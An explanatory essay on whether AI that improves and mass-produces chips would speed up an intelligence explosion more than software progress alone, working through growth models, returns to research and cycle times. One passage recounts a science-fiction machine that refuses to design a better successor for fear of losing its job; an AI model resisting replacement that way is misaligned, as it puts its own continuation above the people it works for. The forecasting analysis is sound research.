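# Whether AI that improves hardware speeds up takeoff more than software alone

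## The three feedback loops and what "takeoff" means

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) roughly as capable as people to AI far beyond them. Some researchers expect it to last months, others five to twenty years. The fast forecasts rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems help to do AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems do more of the next round of research. Most writing on takeoff focuses on software, the programs and training methods used to create and run AI systems on computer chips. But AI could also speed up its own development through hardware, by designing better chips and, with robots, by building more chip factories, power plants and robots. The dispute is over whether these hardware loops would change the course of a takeoff or arrive too late to matter much.

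### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

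Good used "machine" to mean a physical thing. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters connecting its parts, and guessed that if a machine of ordinary human intelligence were possible, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good didn't see this as a great obstacle, because the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment", which is a small-scale hardware loop. Later usage focuses more on software but still includes hardware. The Alignment Forum's entry *intelligence explosion* gives an AI that rewrites its own software as the stereotypical case, but also counts one that seizes the internet's computing power or works out how to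 build new, microscopic computers.

Good's argument has two gaps. A design is not yet a machine: somebody has to build it, which takes time, materials and money. And each improvement might be harder to find than the last, in which case the series would slow down instead of exploding. So "unquestionably" was too strong. (Good also thought it more likely than not that the ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.)

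### How to measure a takeoff

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI. It depends on how many chips there are and how good they are. With more compute, a developer can train a more capable system and run more copies of the one it already has. If that system does research, running more copies is like adding research staff.

Better software has much the same effect as more chips, since it gets more out of each one. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, therefore counts the two together as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method needs a tenth of the calculations that an older one needed for the same result, every chip counts for ten. For the largest training run at any given time, Davidson splits the quantity into three factors:

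effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Software and hardware gains multiply, so software that is ten times as efficient, running on ten times as much hardware, gives a hundredfold gain. People in the field count these gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they can then add them, so that one from software and one from hardware make two.

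*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken three orders of magnitude of effective compute. It puts recent growth in effective compute at roughly tenfold a year, with compute growing about 4.2-fold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. On those figures, compute supplies somewhat more than half of the growth, counted in orders of magnitude. People still do most of the work of making the chips. A takeoff driven by software alone would not have this growth in compute.

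The yardstick is rough. Some software advances make an existing kind of AI cheaper to run, while others produce an AI that can do things no earlier one could. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, admit that nobody yet knows how a single number should weigh the two.

Definitions of takeoff also differ in where it begins and ends, which affects how much hardware seems to matter. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. Chip factories can't be built in days, so new hardware plays no part in a takeoff that fast. Davidson starts much earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and ends at 100%. Over that span people and AI have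 time to improve chips and buy more of them, and his model includes both. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, measures takeoff from AI that can do all of a leading AI developer's coding to superintelligence.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

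### Returns to research

Whether a loop speeds up or peters out depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times output doubles when accumulated research effort doubles once. Output is efficiency for software and might be computation per dollar for chips. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that each doubling of output also doubles the research staff, and that twice the staff does twice as much research in a month. Suppose also that the first doubling takes twelve months.

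With *r* at 0.5, each doubling of output requires two doublings of accumulated research, so it takes four times as much new work as the previous doubling. The staff is only twice as large, so the work takes twice as long. The second doubling takes 24 months and the third takes 48, so progress continues but keeps slowing. With *r* at 1, the work and the staff both double each time, and every doubling takes twelve months. With *r* at 2, the work grows by only about 41% each time while the staff doubles, so the second doubling takes eight and a half months, the third six, and the fourth a little over four.

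| *r* | Successive doublings of output, in months | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | slows down |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | keeps a steady rate |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | accelerates |

If the pattern in the bottom row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, which is impossible. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* deals with this by treating *r* as variable. It falls below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits, so progress accelerates during only one part of an S-shaped curve.

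The value of *r* depends on what counts as research effort. Chan and colleagues note that counting labour alone gives a lower *r* than counting labour, data and compute together. Comparing *r* for chips with *r* for software is therefore of little use if the two figures count different inputs. An intelligence explosion also does not strictly require *r* above 1. Replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones would speed up progress at once, and Davidson and colleagues allow that a large enough jump could count as an intelligence explosion even if progress never sped up again.

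### The three loops

In a paper from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, Davidson and colleagues divide the ways AI can feed back into AI development into three loops.

In the software loop, AI takes over from the researchers and engineers at AI developers such as OpenAI who improve algorithms, training data and the techniques that refine a model after its main training. In each cycle, AI finds a better method and uses it to train a new model, which then does research itself. The training run takes up most of the cycle.

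In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips, and the number of factories need not grow. AI has to do the research and design work of the whole semiconductor industry, including Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Each cycle starts with a better chip design or manufacturing process. Factories adopt it and make enough new chips to form a good share of the world's stock. Developers then use those chips to train and run better AI, which does more chip research.

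In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips. They have to take over all the labour of building and running chip factories (fabs) and of mining and transporting the materials. Robots build a fab, the fab makes chips, and the chips train and run AI that designs better robots, which build more fabs. A new fab currently takes years to build.

The authors expect AI to take over these jobs in the order just given. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate training data for it themselves and observe their own staff doing it. Because the cycle is short, automating software first also most benefits anyone who wants better AI quickly. Chip research also happens largely on computers, but AI developers have trouble getting data on it because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that do not build AI. Its tasks are also more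 varied, and testing an idea usually requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it requires physical skill at every point of a long supply chain, and robotics has advanced slowly compared with AI.

Events since March 2025 fit the first step of this order. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic, a leading AI company, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work by itself, with people overseeing it only in broad terms; by August it did 26%. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, records that some observers see the beginnings of Good's loop in such work, while others see more mundane tools in a process that people drive. The 26% figure makes the second view harder to defend, although people still do most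 of the work.

The three loops overlap, and the authors call the choice of three "somewhat arbitrary". For example, a better manufacturing process counts as chip technology, but it can also raise chip quantity by getting more chips out of the same fab. A new Nvidia design can often go into production without delay, whereas a new ASML machine has to be built and installed first. So AI might speed up some chip design quite early, long before it could replace all of ASML's engineers.

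*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a weaker form of the hardware loop that already exists, in which AI earns revenue, the revenue buys chips, and the chips run more and better AI, which earns more. According to the article, the leading AI companies have been multiplying their compute by three to four each year and their revenue by four to five. People still build the fabs, so this falls short of the chip production loop as Davidson and colleagues define it. But when robots come, they would add to an expansion that is already under way.

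The authors derive three kinds of intelligence explosion from the three loops. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion needs the software and chip technology loops, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. They leave out other combinations, such as chips without software, because they expect each new loop to add to the ones already running. AI will probably take over software research before chip research. Even if software progress has stalled by then, better chips would make more progress possible, for instance through programs written for the new designs.

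### Adding a loop and needing one

Adding the chip technology loop can only make progress faster. Yet Davidson and colleagues also say that an AI-technology explosion would probably be less sudden than a software explosion, and a full-stack explosion less sudden still. Readers often find these claims hard to reconcile.

Two hypothetical cases, with invented numbers, show the difference between hardware helping and hardware being necessary. In the first, the software loop is strong enough to take AI from human level to far beyond it in twelve months on its own. Adding the hardware loops shortens that to eleven months, because few new chips arrive in time to help. In the second, software research hits diminishing returns and stalls halfway. The hardware loops then get AI the rest of the way in eight years, and without them it would never get there. Hardware helps in both cases, but someone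 who learns only that takeoff *needed* hardware should infer that the software loop was weak and expect the eight-year case.

The same pattern appears in a forecast. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy, so Eli Lifland, a co-author, adjusted its results by judgement. He raised the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year only from 26% to 30%, but raised the chance of doing so in under three years from 43% to 60%. Automated hardware was a main reason for the larger increase, because it could still bring superintelligence within three years if AI's improving research skill did not set off an explosion by itself. These numbers are one forecaster's guesses, but they are what we would expect if hardware adds little to the fastest takeoffs and makes some others possible that software alone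 could not complete.

Forecasters of "fast" and "slow" takeoff disagree in large part about which feedback loop matters most. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. One, largely from mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, emphasizes the algorithmic loop and expects an intelligence explosion over three to twelve months. The other, mostly economists, expects software to play a minimal part, with chips and robots driving a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years.

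Davidson and colleagues also describe mixed cases. In the "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and the hardware loops speed up later from a slow start. In their "rapid" scenario, software gains six orders of magnitude or more over some months. The resulting AI is good enough to shorten chip-making delays considerably, so hardware becomes the main driver before progress noticeably slows. The "gradual" scenario has no software explosion. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and accelerates as all three loops operate.

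### Four separate questions

Whether hardware speeds up takeoff is therefore several questions, which need different evidence. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* similarly distinguishes the initial speed-up when AI takes over from people, any later acceleration, the peak rate of growth and the eventual plateau.

Hardware raises four questions about takeoff. The first is whether it makes acceleration more likely, which depends mainly on the returns to chip research and on whether robots can build more robots. The second is whether it makes progress faster, which is a separate question because a loop with high returns can still be slow if each cycle takes years. The third is how many orders of magnitude of progress could come from better and more numerous chips, beyond what software can get out of existing ones. The fourth is when AI and robots could do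 enough of the work for a hardware loop to begin.

The same loop can rank high on one question and low on another. Davidson and colleagues rate chip production as the most likely of the three to sustain acceleration by itself, but also as the last to start and the slowest to complete a cycle. The questions are also related, because a higher ceiling gives an accelerating loop more time to accelerate. How much hardware could add therefore affects the top speed that progress might eventually reach, even if it has no effect on the first few years.

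## Growth models that put software and hardware in one system

Economists use growth models, sets of equations that link research effort to the pace of technical progress, to work out whether a feedback loop speeds up or dies away. The US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines software research, chip research, other research and ordinary production in one model. Growth is explosive, in the paper's sense, if its rate keeps rising. The equations can then reach infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. In the paper's simplest simulation, that date comes within six years if AI does all of software research and only 5% of the work in the other sectors.

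It isn't obvious why 5% should matter. The reason becomes clear if we build the model up one part at a time.

### One technology

Take software first. Let S be its efficiency and R the amount of research done each year. The usual assumption is

growth rate of S = c × R^λ ÷ S^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up. At 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress, and below 1 researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. The returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β.

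While people do the research, S can grow at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too. S then grows *r* times as fast as that number. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this literature, cites an estimate of about one third for *r* in the economy as a whole. At that value, a research workforce that grows by 3% a year produces progress of 1% a year.

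Full automation ties R to S. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with S and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

with a different constant. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which is the familiar condition that *r* exceeds 1. The time left before the accelerating equation reaches infinity is 1 divided by (λ − β) and by the current growth rate. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and S growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, that is ten years.

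So the date depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just on their ratio, *r*. With λ at 0.06 and β at 0.05, *r* is still 1.2, but the wait is a hundred years. Trammell and Korinek point out that the best-known estimates of *r*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, give only the ratio, so they don't show whether λ and β are both high or both low.

### Software and chips together

Chips enter the model through a variable H for their quality, meaning the computation that a dollar buys. AI researchers run on chips, so the size of the AI workforce depends on S multiplied by H, and an advance in either software or hardware adds AI researchers to both fields. For example, better chips can run more AI programmers, whose better software lets the same chips run more AI chip designers. Diminishing returns work against these effects, which are called spillovers.

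Write gS and gH for the growth rates of software and chip quality. Each improvement in chips speeds up software research, by an amount that depends on the strength of the spillover. Each improvement in software slows it down, because the next idea is harder to find. Software progress therefore accelerates when

spillover from chips to software × gH > diminishing returns in software × gS

and chip progress accelerates when

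spillover from software to chips × gS > diminishing returns in chips × gH

Multiply the two lines together and the growth rates cancel. For both fields to accelerate, the product of the two spillovers must exceed the product of the two diminishing returns. (Diminishing returns are net here: they already allow for the extra AI staff that a field's own progress provides. If that net figure is negative, the field explodes without help.)

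Two feedback loops that would each slow down alone can therefore produce explosive growth together. Suppose that AI does all the research in both fields, that λ is 1 in both, and that β is 2 for software and 1.25 for chips. Then *r* is 0.5 for software and 0.8 for chips, so neither field could accelerate alone. A 1% gain in software makes further software progress 2% harder but adds 1% more AI researchers, a net drag of 1. For chips the net drag is 0.25. A 1% gain in either field also gives the other 1% more researchers, so each spillover is 1. Growth is explosive because the product of the spillovers, 1, is well above the product of the drags, 0.25.

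When people still do some of the research, the spillovers are weaker. In the basic version of the model, the automation share *f* works as an exponent:

research input = (human researchers)^(1−f) × (AI researchers)^f

If *f* is 20% and the AI workforce grows by 10% a year, research input grows by only 2% a year. Putting these shares into the product rule and cancelling terms leaves something much simpler. Software and chips together explode if

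fS·rS + fH·rH > 1

where fS and rS are the automation share and the returns to research in software, and fH and rH are the same for hardware. In the example above the sum is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. Each field contributes its own returns, scaled down by how much of its research AI does, and the contributions simply add.

### Output that pays for more chips

The models so far have kept the number of chips fixed. Davidson and colleagues add a feedback loop in which AI raises the economy's output and some of that output buys more chips. The AI workforce is then S × H × K, where K is the amount spent on chips. The same three factors make up effective compute. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, K grows as fast as output.

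We can see when the whole system accelerates by supposing that the AI workforce is growing by 10% a year and tracing that growth around each loop.

Input to software research grows by fS × 10%, and software efficiency grows rS times as fast, or by fS·rS × 10%. By the same reasoning, chip quality grows by fH·rH × 10%.

A third kind of research improves general technology, from farming methods to logistics. Its automation share is fA and its returns are rA. This research directly raises output by fA·rA × 10%. Part of the extra output then becomes new buildings and machines, which raise output again. If α (alpha) is capital's share of income, a 1% initial gain leads to another α%, then α²%, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − α)%.

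Finally, AI does a share fY of the labour in ordinary production, so total labour there grows by fY × 10%. Output grows by the same percentage once investment in other capital has caught up.

All four effects return to the AI workforce, as better software, better chips or more money for chips. If together they come to more than the 10% we started with, growth feeds itself and accelerates. Dividing by 10% gives the explosion condition:

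fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

Without the software and hardware terms, and with people still doing the production, the condition reduces to one that Trammell and Korinek derive for a single technology. Automated research then leads to explosive growth only if *r*/(1 − α) is above 1. If *r* is a third and the labour share, 1 − α, is a little over 60%, this ratio is about 0.53, so automating all general research would not be enough to cause explosive growth.

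In the short run, the economic loop can advance before output grows, because a society can spend a larger share of its output on chips. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers worldwide, and the capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Spending on information-processing equipment was under 2% of US output in 2024. Raising that share could produce a large burst of research, though such a shift can happen only once.

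### What the numbers imply

Davidson and colleagues set rS at about 1 and rH at about 5, values inferred from how much research past doublings of software and chip performance took. The condition then reads roughly

fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1

Automating one percentage point of chip research contributes as much toward the threshold as automating five points of software research. To reach the threshold, AI would have to automate about 100% of software research alone or 20% of chip research alone. If it automates both equally, it would have to do 17% of each, and if it automates all four sectors equally, it would have to do 13% of each.

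Fully automating software research and automating 5% of every other sector gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 + 0.05, or about 1.33. Software alone brings the total to 1, which is exactly the threshold. The other sectors add 0.33, and about three quarters of that comes from chip research.

The thresholds therefore depend heavily on the value of 5 for returns to chip research. If chip research instead had returns of 1, like software, or if chips stayed at 5 and software had returns of 1.5, the thresholds would change as follows.

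| | Authors' values | rH = 1 | rS = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Both, equally | 17% | 50% | 15% |
| All four sectors, equally | 13% | 28% | 12% |
| Sum with full software automation and 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.83 |

When AI works on software and chips together, lower returns to chip research (rH) triple the share of research it must automate for growth to explode. If AI fully automates software research, growth still explodes with the lower returns, because software alone is already at the threshold and any positive contribution from elsewhere pushes the sum above it. But if AI does only 80% of software research and 5% of everything else, the sum is 1.13 with rH at 5 and 0.93 with rH at 1, so growth passes the threshold of 1 only with the higher returns.

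Software alone can produce an explosion only if its returns, rS, are above 1. Hardware still raises the sum in that case, but it is indispensable when rS is lower. If software is fully automated, everything else is 5% automated, and the returns in hardware, rH, are 5, an explosion requires rS to be above only about 0.67. This difference is sizeable because rS is uncertain and close to 1. It is the clearest way a hardware loop makes acceleration more likely, and it doesn't require AI to do most chip research.

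Forethought earlier estimated the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Basil Halperin and Tom Houlden, two of the economists behind the later model, also supplied the mathematics for that judgement. One would expect odds of about 50% for software if the best guess of rS is about 1. The 65% for chip technology looks cautious beside an rH of 5, because the loop would stay above the threshold even if the true returns were only a quarter of that estimate.

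In a simulation of the model calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, the singularity comes after about six years with full software automation and 5% automation elsewhere. With 80% software automation and 5% elsewhere, it takes about 16 years. If AI instead automates every sector to the same degree, it takes about 16 years at 15% automation and about nine at 20%.

The sum exceeds 1 by 0.33 in the six-year case and by 0.13 in the 16-year case. The wait grows by about the same factor as the excess shrinks, much as the one-technology formula would suggest. Lowering rH to 1 also cuts the excess in the six-year case to 0.13, so a rough guess is that the singularity would then be closer to 16 years away than six. But automating 20% of everything gives a sum of about 1.5, well above the 1.33 of the six-year case, and the singularity still arrives three years later. This is because the date also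 depends on how fast each sector is advancing at the start, and software is advancing much faster than the economy at large.

### Machines that make machines

Ordinary production has a coefficient of 1 in the condition, a fifth of that for chip research, but it does not depend on any estimate of the returns to research. If AI and robots do all the labour of production, fY is 1 and the system is at the threshold even with no automated research.

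Trammell and Korinek explain that if a machine can fully replace a worker, it can also help build more machines. Growth then depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. Even if that number stays constant, the stock of machines grows exponentially, because a shortage of workers no longer limits it. If ordinary human research raises the number, growth accelerates. In their example, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

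They conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone might not. With *r* at a third and a slowly growing population, automating research would only raise the long-run growth rate from a third of population growth to half of it, though a temporary boom could come first as more capital went into research. They also note that automating research could make growth more explosive than automating production would, if the returns to research are high enough.

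This is good evidence for a hardware loop, specifically in chip production. If ideas are getting harder to find, which is disputed, that would slow robot factories that build more robot factories only much later. The supply of land, energy and minerals does limit them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. If that share stays constant, fully automating production makes growth settle at about twenty times the rate of technical progress instead of accelerating without limit, so progress of 1% a year would give growth of 20%. If resources become a harder constraint than that, growth eventually slows even with both production and research automated, but only after a substantial period of acceleration.

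None of this is visible in economic data yet. In 2025 capital and labour still behaved as complements, and growth was not rising. This is what we would expect, since AI and robots do so little of the physical work.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The exponent *f* in the basic model reflects a generous assumption that adding AI workers always raises research input, even when AI does only a small share of the tasks. If AI does 5% of the tasks in chip research, each millionfold increase in the AI workforce doubles research input, without limit. In practice, the tasks AI doesn't do often hold back progress, as when a team with unlimited simulations still has to wait for somebody to run the experiment.

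Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. The basic model sets σ at 1. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and the tasks that AI cannot do cap total output, however good AI gets at the rest.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculated how low the ceiling can be. His main example corresponds to a σ of one half, which makes research output a kind of average that the smallest inputs dominate. In his formula, infinitely productive AI in tasks that take up 5% of a research budget would raise the rate of progress by only 11%, far short of a singularity.

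The share of research tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them, though increasing that share speeds up progress only slowly at first. Machines of all kinds account for about a third of research spending today. If they all became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers now do, progress could be up to four times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require AI to do at least about half of those human tasks, and at 90% the limit would be 225 times.

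Jones bases his case for such a low σ partly on an earlier study he co-wrote, which estimated σ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median close to one half. That study looked at differences between people working together, and machines might combine differently. He also argues that a computer does in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that much faster. He expects a "double bottleneck", because slow-moving research fields will in turn hold back the wider economy.

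This objection applies more strongly to hardware than to software. Jones expects enormous gains in areas where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics or software design, and modest ones where experiments are a large part, such as drug development. Chip research depends heavily on physical experiments, so the hardware term, which has the coefficient of 5, is also the one where a small automation share is least likely to have its full effect.

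Davidson and colleagues address bottlenecks in an extension of their model where human and AI work are complements. They argue that the share of tasks automated will rise over time. Growth can still be explosive if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but not if some essential tasks are never automated. Their headline case of 5% automation therefore holds only if that share keeps rising.

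### How fast is fast enough?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives an exact answer for the software loop with a fixed stock of chips. If AI were infinitely cheap, research would still be limited by the human researchers crowded onto the tasks that only people can do. That ceiling is proportional to

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, his main value, halving the human-only share raises the ceiling nearly sixfold. For an explosion, the ceiling and the supply of AI labour beneath it must both rise fast enough to outrun diminishing returns. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, people become the bottleneck, while learning new tasks without efficiency gains spreads the same chips over more work.

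Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides the growth of AI's output per unit of compute by the growth of research staff and gets 1.07. For capability, he measures the spread of automation by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation group METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to added compute. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, which puts the returns for capability at 3.45.

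Both central figures are above 1, but the uncertainty is wide. When Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from their plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49% of draws, only the capability requirement held in 37%, only the efficiency requirement held in 7%, and neither held in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws.

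This has an implication for hardware that his model doesn't cover. The supply of AI labour is efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips, so more or better chips would ease the labour shortage that is usually the binding constraint. In 37% of draws, AI learns new tasks quickly enough but lacks the labour to do them, and a hardware loop could supply the missing labour. More chips would also help AI learn new tasks faster, since more than half of the growth in time horizons came from added compute.

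Jones and Tonetti (2026) present the slower view in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft whose numbers they call preliminary. They set σ at 0.3 and look at the whole US economy. Software makes up about 2% of it, and making all software work infinitely productive overnight would raise output by 2% at most on their preferred assumptions. Doing the same for cognitive labour, roughly a third of the economy, would add 18%.

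Those two figures weaken the feedback argument less than they seem to. They hold technology outside the automated tasks fixed, so they exclude the effect of AI software designing better chips. Output is also a poor measure of takeoff, because AI could become far more capable than people well before national income reflected it.

Their simulations include feedback, with AI automating both production and research. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen across US business, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the entire economy behaves like the computer industry instead, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth never becomes infinite in either version. In the slower version, the paths with and without that limit are indistinguishable for the next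 75 years, so growth statistics would be of little use in telling which path we were on.

Charles Jones also argues, more generally, in a companion essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the large gains.

The two camps agree on much of the mathematics but disagree about how fast the human share of work shrinks. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, people did 67% of tasks in US business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, a halving about every 40 years. Tadepalli's figures imply that software progress alone halves the human-only share of AI research about every seven months.

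These rates describe different kinds of work, and each has weaknesses. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". Tadepalli assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, and that research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as METR's 96 test tasks. His rate is more relevant to software research because it comes from current AI doing similar work. The 40-year rate may be closer for building fabs and installing machines until robots improve. Chip research lies somewhere between the two, and the case for an early hardware contribution depends on it being closer to software research.

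### Delays, limits and training runs

The model of Davidson and colleagues leaves out three things that affect software and hardware differently.

The model has no construction delays. Output becomes chips immediately, and a better chip design immediately raises the quality of computing. A new fab takes years to build, so a six-year forecast leaves time for very few rounds of construction. Software is delayed much less, because a better program can run on existing machines. Adding delays to the model would not by itself lower the returns to chip research, but it would make the forecast date later and shift the early part of any acceleration towards software.

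The model also leaves out physical limits. It keeps the returns to research constant however good chips and programs become, which is the only reason the equations can reach infinity. The six-year figure is better read as the time by which growth would have become extremely fast, unless one of the technologies reached its limits first. If software reached its limits early, further progress would depend on chips and production. If chip quality reached its limits early, the loss would be greater than the model's equal treatment of the fields suggests, because chip research contributes so much of the sum.

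The model also leaves out training compute. It counts chips only for running AI workers, but developers also use them to train new AI systems and test ideas. Chan and colleagues warn that limited compute for experiments, or limited data for training, may slow software progress. Tadepalli leaves these uses out as well. Trammell and Korinek suggest that research may also need information that only real economic activity generates, in which case even a huge number of brilliant AI researchers would eventually run short of it. All of these omissions make the software loop look stronger than it is. In a software-only takeoff, AI researchers, experiments and training runs have to share a fixed stock of chips, and each new chip from the hardware loops would ease that competition.

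## How the length of each cycle limits acceleration

The growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues leaves out the delay in each loop, whether for a training run, a stock of new chips or a new factory. These delays determine whether a feedback loop can reach infinity, and they differ enormously between software and hardware.

### Solomonoff's model

The early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled something close to the chip technology loop in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Starting from the trend called Moore's Law, he assumed that the cost of computing halved about every four years and that the pace of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then allow for more artificial scientists, who would cut the cost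 even faster.

Let N be the size of the research community relative to the human one, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and m the yearly spending on artificial scientists. Solomonoff's equations are then

yearly increase in N = m × x

growth rate of x = 0.17 × N

The constant 0.17 makes x double every four years when N is 1. For any positive m, N reaches infinity at a finite date. This takes a little over four and a half years if the yearly budget would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and about 21 with a hundredth, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations break down near that point, but he still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years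 of the tenth-budget case.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, boils the model down to simpler arithmetic. Suppose that chips take two years to double in speed, and that AI researchers running on those chips do all the work of improving them. Doubling the speed of the chips also doubles the speed of the researchers, who finish the next doubling in half the time. The doublings take

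2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each doubling uses up half of the time left before the four-year mark, so infinitely many of them fit in.

The example assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, although ideas usually get harder to find. Diminishing returns alone may not change much, though. If *r* is 5, the value that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues infer for chips, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and the series still ends after about 4.7 years. It goes on forever only if *r* is 1 or below.

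The assumption that faster computers mean proportionally faster research is more fragile. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998, and thought it would be badly wrong to expect chip progress to fall back to about its 1998 pace. Computers are only one of many tools that human engineers use, so Solomonoff's argument works only if the computers themselves are the engineers.

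The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) that computing power still becomes infinite in finite time if it grows only as the square of accumulated knowledge, but grows exponentially if it is directly proportional to knowledge. His *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) found that the threshold between these outcomes is barely above direct proportion.

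### Generation time

In the growth models, feedback is continuous. Ord points out that real feedback comes in steps, and compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are so short that the listener hears a smooth howl. In AI development, a step can last months or years, so continuous equations may describe it poorly.

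Ord uses "generation time" for the time needed to go once round the loop. Doubling time differs because it also depends on how much each round achieves. A one-year cycle that doubles output and a two-year cycle that quadruples it have the same doubling time.

The difference matters because doubling times can shrink towards zero while generation time stays fixed. Suppose that every cycle takes exactly one year, and that successive cycles multiply output by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, then 1.5, and after four years output is 32,768 times its starting level. Output will still be finite after forty years, because only forty cycles will have happened, even though on a chart it would appear to be heading towards infinity.

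By Ord's theorem, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total and the gains from them do not.

If the cycle lengths add up to infinity, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can never exceed the starting level plus that total, no matter how many cycles take place. But if the lengths have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many cycles finish by some date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

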